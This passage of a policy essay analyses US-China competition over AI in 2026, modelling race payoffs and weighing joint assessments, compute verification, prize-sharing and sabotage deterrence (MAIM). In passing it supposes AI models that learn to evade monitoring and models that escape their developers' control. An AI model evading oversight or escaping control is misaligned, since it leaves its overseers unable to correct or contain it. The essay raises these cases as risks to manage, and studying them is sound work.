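China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, since Xinhua's report is short and Xi's wider formula could include military decisions. But a government can easily deny an undertaking that only the other side has published. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. That article deserves less trust, because it also reports an agreement to extend the trade truce, while Reuters described the extension as still undecided. Neither Reuters nor Xinhua mentions the round of AI talks due that month.

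On the Monday before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The *Qiushi* essay, which complained about export controls, came out the same day. The journal's website posted it at nine in the morning in Beijing, when it was still Sunday in Washington, so it was not a reply. Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the military agreement. He said the American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

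He was right that the two are compatible, so the agreements reveal little about what either government believes. A hotline or a ban on fully automatic attacks lowers the risk of disaster without slowing anyone's research. Neither is a costly signal, because a state with the arms-race view would accept both as readily as one with the stag-hunt view.

The chip controls are more costly but also ambiguous, because an American government would want to slow China down if it held the arms-race view, or if it held the stag-hunt view and expected China to race. The policy has also been inconsistent, since the administration had earlier let Nvidia sell the H200 to China for a fee. Bessent acknowledged, but played down, that he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had differed over chip restrictions, a disagreement left out of any model that gives the United States a single set of payoffs.

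### The mixture of views that fits best

The American government's record fits the arms-race view best. Its plan, the president's remarks and its export controls all favour racing, and none of them depends on what China does. The talk of guardrails since September has softened the tone but has not yet affected the pace of development. Amodei and others who hold something like the stag-hunt view have influence, but they do not set policy.

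The evidence on Beijing is harder to interpret. Beijing has let its laboratories pursue self-improving AI and wants more chips for them, which is inconsistent with the mutual-suicide view. It may instead hold a weak form of the stag-hunt view, with a modest fear of catastrophe and a modest expected gain from winning, or it may hold the arms-race view and find the language of safety useful because it is behind. Its emphasis on adoption and the *Qiushi* warning both slightly favour the stag-hunt view. If Beijing does hold that view, the situation most resembles the case in which only one state sees a stag hunt and knows that its rival does not. Both states then race, as they would if both saw an arms race.

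Only a real American slowdown would show decisively how Beijing would respond, and none has occurred. The popular argument that America cannot slow down because China will not, which Thompson sets out at the start of his article, therefore rests on an untested assumption about how China would respond. Sheehan thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real, even though he doubts that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance.

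Each side portrays the other as trying to win. Trump's talk of a conspiracy implies that China would exploit an American pause. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries. Jervis expected such suspicion even between two states that want only security, so its presence doesn't show whether it is justified.

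Not every Chinese observer treats Washington as a single actor. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, sees a deep conflict within the US government over who controls AI. Zhou notes that the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk even as the American military reportedly uses AI to choose targets. But Zhou also celebrates the rise of Chinese models in international rankings and writes that major countries everywhere see AI as high ground to seize.

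Public statements can change an estimate of a government's beliefs, but usually not by much. Suppose an observer thinks Beijing is equally likely to hold the stag-hunt view or the arms-race view, and that a stag-hunt government would allow a warning like the one in *Qiushi* 60 percent of the time. An arms-race government might allow it 30 percent of the time, to look responsible or to encourage American caution. After reading the essay, the observer should put the chance of the stag-hunt view at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67 percent. If c is 3 and d is 2.4, a stag-hunt government in Washington would need 80 percent confidence that China would hold back. The essay would not provide that confidence even if a Chinese government with the stag-hunt view were certain to hold back.

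In 1983 Reagan began to take Soviet fear seriously when he considered that it might be sincere. The published accounts of the 2026 summits do not show Trump or Xi considering whether the other's fear might be sincere.

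## Ways to avoid the worst outcomes over AI

Proposals for slowing a race over AI differ in how much the two governments have to agree on. A joint scientific assessment helps only if both reach a similar view of the danger, while a threat of sabotage requires no agreement. The table lists the proposals from the most agreement required to the least. As before, c is the shared catastrophe cost, d is the racing advantage and q is a state's confidence that its rival will hold back.

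| Proposal | What the governments must agree on | What it changes | Which state it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment and incident reports | how large the danger is | c | an arms-race state that will listen to evidence |
| Verification | that holding back together beats racing | q | a stag-hunt state that distrusts its rival |
| Prize-sharing and liability | a contract | d, or the penalty for an unsafe system | an arms-race state that expects the contract to hold |
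| Threats of sabotage | nothing | the expected gain from racing | a racer that fears the consequences of an attack |

### Agreeing on the danger

In the running example, a government with the arms-race view prefers joint restraint once it thinks there is more than a 35 percent chance that the danger is large (c = 5) rather than small (c = 1). If it starts at 10 percent, it needs evidence about five times as likely to appear if the danger is large as if it is small.

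A rival's warning is rarely very convincing, because the rival gains if the listener slows down. Test results are more convincing, because each government can repeat the test on its own models. If American researchers report that their models have learned to evade monitoring, Chinese researchers who see the same thing in their own laboratory don't have to trust the Americans. Soviet scientists checked the nuclear winter calculations in much the same way.

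The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists who can compare such evidence. The signatories of the 2024 Venice statement include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cite the Venice dialogue as highlighting the need to verify AI agreements. The Pugwash meetings, the closest Cold War precedent, suggest that such work produces results slowly.

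Governments can also tell each other about AI incidents, as Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to do through a shared channel. The preparatory talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By November the governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

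A government's report of its own failure is more believable than a general warning because it is embarrassing and may reveal that an important project is in trouble. Governments will hesitate to send such reports for the same reasons. Experts quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see more room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. Alerts about hackers could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither government would learn much from them about whether developers can control their own models.

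Evidence of AI's power can also give governments a reason to race. If a test shows that a model can do AI research without human help, that suggests the model might be hard to control, but also that its owner might pull far ahead. Suppose the result raises a government's c from 1 to 3 and the gap between winning and losing from 8 to 12. Its d rises from 2.4 to 3.6, so it still races. A joint assessment therefore needs to examine what a winner could do with its lead, as well as what could go wrong. It should also be public, because a government persuaded in private would not know whether its rival had been persuaded too.

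### Whether a limited disaster would persuade a racer

Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would slow the race, though some people expect one to work where reports fail. His reason is that D, the loss from a catastrophe, cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The disasters he imagines are a trading program that crashes the markets, a system that cuts off power to hospitals while balancing the grid, and terrorists who use an open model to make a new pathogen.

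A disaster could even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If AGI is worth 10, the investment is 1, and the harm from an AGI disaster (D) is 20, leading is better than following by 6. If a disaster convinces the state that D is 40, leading is better by 8.

But an accident is also evidence about how often AI fails, and Tan's argument holds that probability fixed. If both states think AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, leading is better than being second by 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If an accident lowers their estimate to 5 percent, leading is worse by 0.5, and each would rather be second. The estimate has to fall below 10 percent in this example, so only a very alarming accident would be enough. Whose system failed also matters, because an accident in a rival's laboratory makes a state think it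 is the safer developer and should hurry, while one in its own has the opposite effect.

A public disaster could also help states that have not yet committed themselves to racing. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, if the disaster raised both governments' c from 1 to 4, they would move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and each would know that the other had seen the same event. Each would still need 60 percent confidence that the other would hold back, which the disaster would not give them. Such a warning would therefore help more if the two countries already had a way to check on each other.

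There may never be one decisive shock. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr expects a long series of separate incidents, some caused by criminals and others by models that escape control. Jervis argued that people explain away contrary evidence more easily when it arrives in small pieces. If he was right, such a series could change fewer minds than a single disaster that did the same total damage.

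### Checking that the rival has stopped

Verification is any process that lets states judge whether others are keeping an agreement. If the rival really is holding back, verification raises q, which is what two states in a perceptual dilemma need.

Suppose both states put c at 5 and each is 35 percent confident in the other. Each needs 48 percent to hold back, so both race although neither wants to. They then agree to a short trial halt with an inspection that an honest state always passes and a cheat passes half the time. If the rival passes, a state's confidence rises to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5), or 52 percent, just above the 48 percent it needs. A state that puts c at 3 needs 80 percent. Three independent inspections of this kind would miss only one cheat in eight, and if the rival passed all three, the state's confidence would rise from 35 to 81 percent.

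*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes something similar, with more than 20 mechanisms arranged in six layers. Several imperfect layers can be much better than one, but the advantage is smaller if a single trick, such as a secret data centre, defeats them all.

Inspectors would have to check what a rival's computers were doing without learning its secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this.

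1. While a state trains a model, its data centre produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings of characters that fix a record of the data and code without revealing either.
2. The state later sends the data and code to a neutral data centre that both governments built and inspected. The strings prove that it has sent the same material it used in training.
3. Agreed tests run there, and the other government learns only whether the training followed the rules.

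Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the strings, or the two governments could fit recording devices to the network equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues think this second option might take as little as several months of focused work, because the devices would not need the most advanced manufacturing. They acknowledge many open questions about cost and scale. Designing new features into the AI chips themselves would take years, and nobody can fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The governments would still need satellites and spies to look for undeclared data centres.

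They conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. This estimate already assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. Even after those five years, verification of AI weapons would remain limited.

Verification depends on governments wanting it. Harack and colleagues accept that without political will most AI computing will stay unverifiable, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes "substantial political will". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Such tools would address one objection to an agreement, but they would not give a government a reason to want one.

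A committed racer prefers to race at any value of q, so proof that its rival has stopped gives it no reason to stop too. Harack and colleagues compare the lack of verification to the prisoner's dilemma, but seeing the rival's choice does not help when that game is played only once. For verification to help, a state that detects its rival racing has to respond, as in the repeated version of the RAND model. Tan still expects a sprint near the end of the race, so he wants to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the winnings.

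### Making victory worth less

Sharing the prize lowers d without changing anyone's mind about the danger. In the running example, the winner receives 10 and the loser 2. If the winner gave the loser 3, they would receive 7 and 5, and d would fall from 2.4 to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. A state that puts c at 1 would then see the game as a stag hunt, although it would still need 60 percent confidence in its rival.

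Two equal states lose nothing on average by signing, because each is as likely to receive the transfer as to make it. A leader that expected to win 88 percent of the time would give up about 2.3 on average, so it would have much less reason to sign.

In Tan's model, the follower has to receive a share of at least

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

where π is the probability that AGI is safe and I is the cost of the investment. With π at 0.5, D at 20 and I at 1, the share is 10/21, or about 48 percent. It rises towards one half as D grows.

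Giving the follower a smaller share of the prize would do little to discourage states from trying to lead. If the follower received 25 percent, the value of AGI at which a state prefers to lead would rise only from 2 to 4. The value at which deployment is worthwhile in its own right would rise from 22 to about 29, because the leader would keep less of the prize. The suicide region between these two values, where a state deploys a system despite expecting more harm than good from it, would therefore widen.

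Tan's other proposal is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower does not pay it, the liability does not cancel out. Tan sets it at 2D, which here is 40, or four times the AGI's value of 10. Half of that would keep a state from deploying at a loss to itself (before counting the penalty), and the other half would make it take account of its rival's loss.

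Tan proposes that AI developers deposit money in advance, because nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction. They would forfeit the deposit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. He concedes that no country could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and that the scheme suits smaller disasters better. A state that expected complete dominance might also consider it worth the lost deposit.

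Enforcement is the greater difficulty. Tan assumes a regulator that can take money from the leader, but no such body has power over both Washington and Beijing. The two could place deposits in a third country, but a state strong enough to dominate the world could ignore a promise to share its winnings. Prize-sharing is therefore hardest to enforce when the winner's advantage is largest and sharing is most needed.

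In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself not to misuse a decisive lead. He raises the possibility of writing into an American AI's specifications that it must not help overthrow foreign governments. China would then need a way to check what the AI had been trained to do.

Rival states can avoid part of the problem by sharing AI resources before the race ends. Joint ownership of computing power, or early access to each other's models, would give the trailing state something before the leader became too strong to bargain with. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, and cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that touched on national security. Sharing could suit two governments that race because they fear defeat, but a government that wants supremacy would refuse an equal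 share.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They expect states to do this anyway, and argue for making the arrangement more stable. Attacks would escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. One proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over all the research needed to build its successors. This would endanger rival states whether the leading state kept control of the resulting AI or lost it.

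The racer does not have to believe in a catastrophe for this to work, but it does have to expect an attack to leave it worse off than restraint. Suppose a state that puts c at 1 races alone, and a successful attack merely returns it to the 6 it would have had from joint restraint. If attacks succeed half the time, the state gets either 7.4 or 6, so it loses nothing by trying. Sabotage deters it only if

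s × w > (1 − s) × (d − c)

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds and w is the further loss it causes, such as ruined equipment or a risk of war. With s at one half, w has to exceed 1.4. If the state expects the winner to receive 30 instead of 10, its d is 8.4 and w has to exceed 7.4.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it, and that delay is a weak deterrent to a state that hopes to dominate the world. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that large data centres are hard to hide or bury and that their supply chains are fragile. They add that deterrence is useful even if the race continues, because the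 leader must spend money on defence and has a reason to choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable case that deterrence can slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that it would keep every state from racing.

Root is more pessimistic about sabotage. In his basic game, the United States and China sabotage each other. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, and each addition makes the contest less stable. In these models, states sabotage each other because they are racing, and fear of a shared danger might end the race.

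A state that fears shared ruin may still have good reason to threaten sabotage. If State B puts c at 5, it gets −1.4 when A races alone and 6 when both hold back. An attack with an even chance of stopping A is therefore worth 3.7 to B on average, before accounting for retaliation. A state with the mutual-suicide view would not join the race, so a threat may be its only way to influence the racer.

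But a state with the arms-race view would also gain by sabotaging its rival. If both are racing and each puts c at 1, a successful attack raises the attacker's payoff from 5 to 7.4. So when B threatens sabotage, A cannot tell whether B fears AI or wants to win. If A assumes that B also sees an arms race, it will treat the threat as rivalry, protect its data centres and speed up. B will then see A shielding a dangerous project from attack while rushing to finish it. Each has behaved as the other feared, so neither has a reason to question its view of the game.

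B can make its motive clearer by stopping its own project too. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B acts out of fear. If frightened and ambitious states are equally likely to make threats, a threat alone doesn't change that estimate. But if a frightened state would combine the threat with a verified halt to its own project 40 percent of the time, and an ambitious one only 5 percent of the time, A's estimate should rise to 77 percent when it sees both. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own.

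Critics also doubt that a state would know when to attack. Progress towards self-improving AI may come in steps too small to justify a war, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is hard to observe reliably. The MIRI essay argues that the plan is circular, because threats are supposed to force a rival to admit inspectors, but a state needs inspectors to know when its threat applies.

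Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested the threshold. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for other states to notice. However, when both sides are nervous, vagueness may lead a state to attack a project that was never going to cross the threshold.

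Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to do so. He also thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if developers learned to block cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence creates the temptation to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would make the situation less chaotic. They are right about the temptation, but a public doctrine could make such attacks seem more normal.

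Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage will work as predicted. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The 70 percent figure is a forecast about Chinese beliefs that do not seem to be widespread yet. Mazarr notes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which China does not soon face a great disadvantage.

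Mazarr recommends that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to harm. This last measure lowers d without the rival's help, because a well-protected country loses less by coming second. If the loser's payoff rose from 2 to 5, d would fall from 2.4 to 1.5. That would move a state that put c at 2 from the arms-race view to the stag-hunt view, but a state that put c at 1 would still race. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which conflicts with verification because a rival could take it as preparation for a secret race.

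### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Technical work on verification can make an agreement possible before anyone is ready to sign it. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Advanced chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike algorithms or data.

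Nuclear weapons may also limit what the winner of an AI race could do. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A government that believed this would expect to gain less from winning the race and have a lower d. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that beliefs matter more than the facts here, since a state that wrongly thought its rival was about to overcome its deterrent might attack.

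Tan thinks deterrence does not carry over from nuclear weapons to AGI. In his model of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than [I + (1 − π)D]/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With the earlier figures, this threshold is 22, and doubling D raises it to 42. For AGI, the threshold for deploying first stays at 2 however large D is, because a state that waits can still suffer from its rival's mistake. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan concludes that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition".

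However, the comparison assumes that a nuclear rival will not attack if left alone, but that an AI rival will deploy whatever the other state does. A nuclear state that expects an attack also has a reason to strike first, as Soviet planners understood. A sounder distinction is that countries can build nuclear weapons and leave them unused for decades, whereas building or testing an AI system may itself be the dangerous act. Restraint over AI therefore has to start much earlier.

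Governments have also seen no demonstration of AI's danger that settles how likely a catastrophe is. After Hiroshima, they argued about whether a nuclear war could be won, but not about whether the bomb could destroy a city. A comparable demonstration for AI would not necessarily stop a race, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, but it would leave less room for two governments to hold very different estimates of c.

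Restraint may also require a greater sacrifice with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up a warhead loses very little else, but the work that makes AI dangerous could also bring better medicines and faster growth. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House and RAND, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has few uses and visible facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets.

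Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. Such a cartel could help control weapons, though Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules for AI weapons the hardest to verify. The cartel would do little about a civilian model that escaped its developer's control.

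Limits on the largest training projects would cover both civilian and military models while leaving most ordinary uses unaffected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a cap on training compute as a proxy for danger, because the science of AI safety cannot yet support a more direct test. A government that already feared AI might accept such a rough measure, but one that did not would see it as a limit on its most promising industry, imposed without evidence of the danger.
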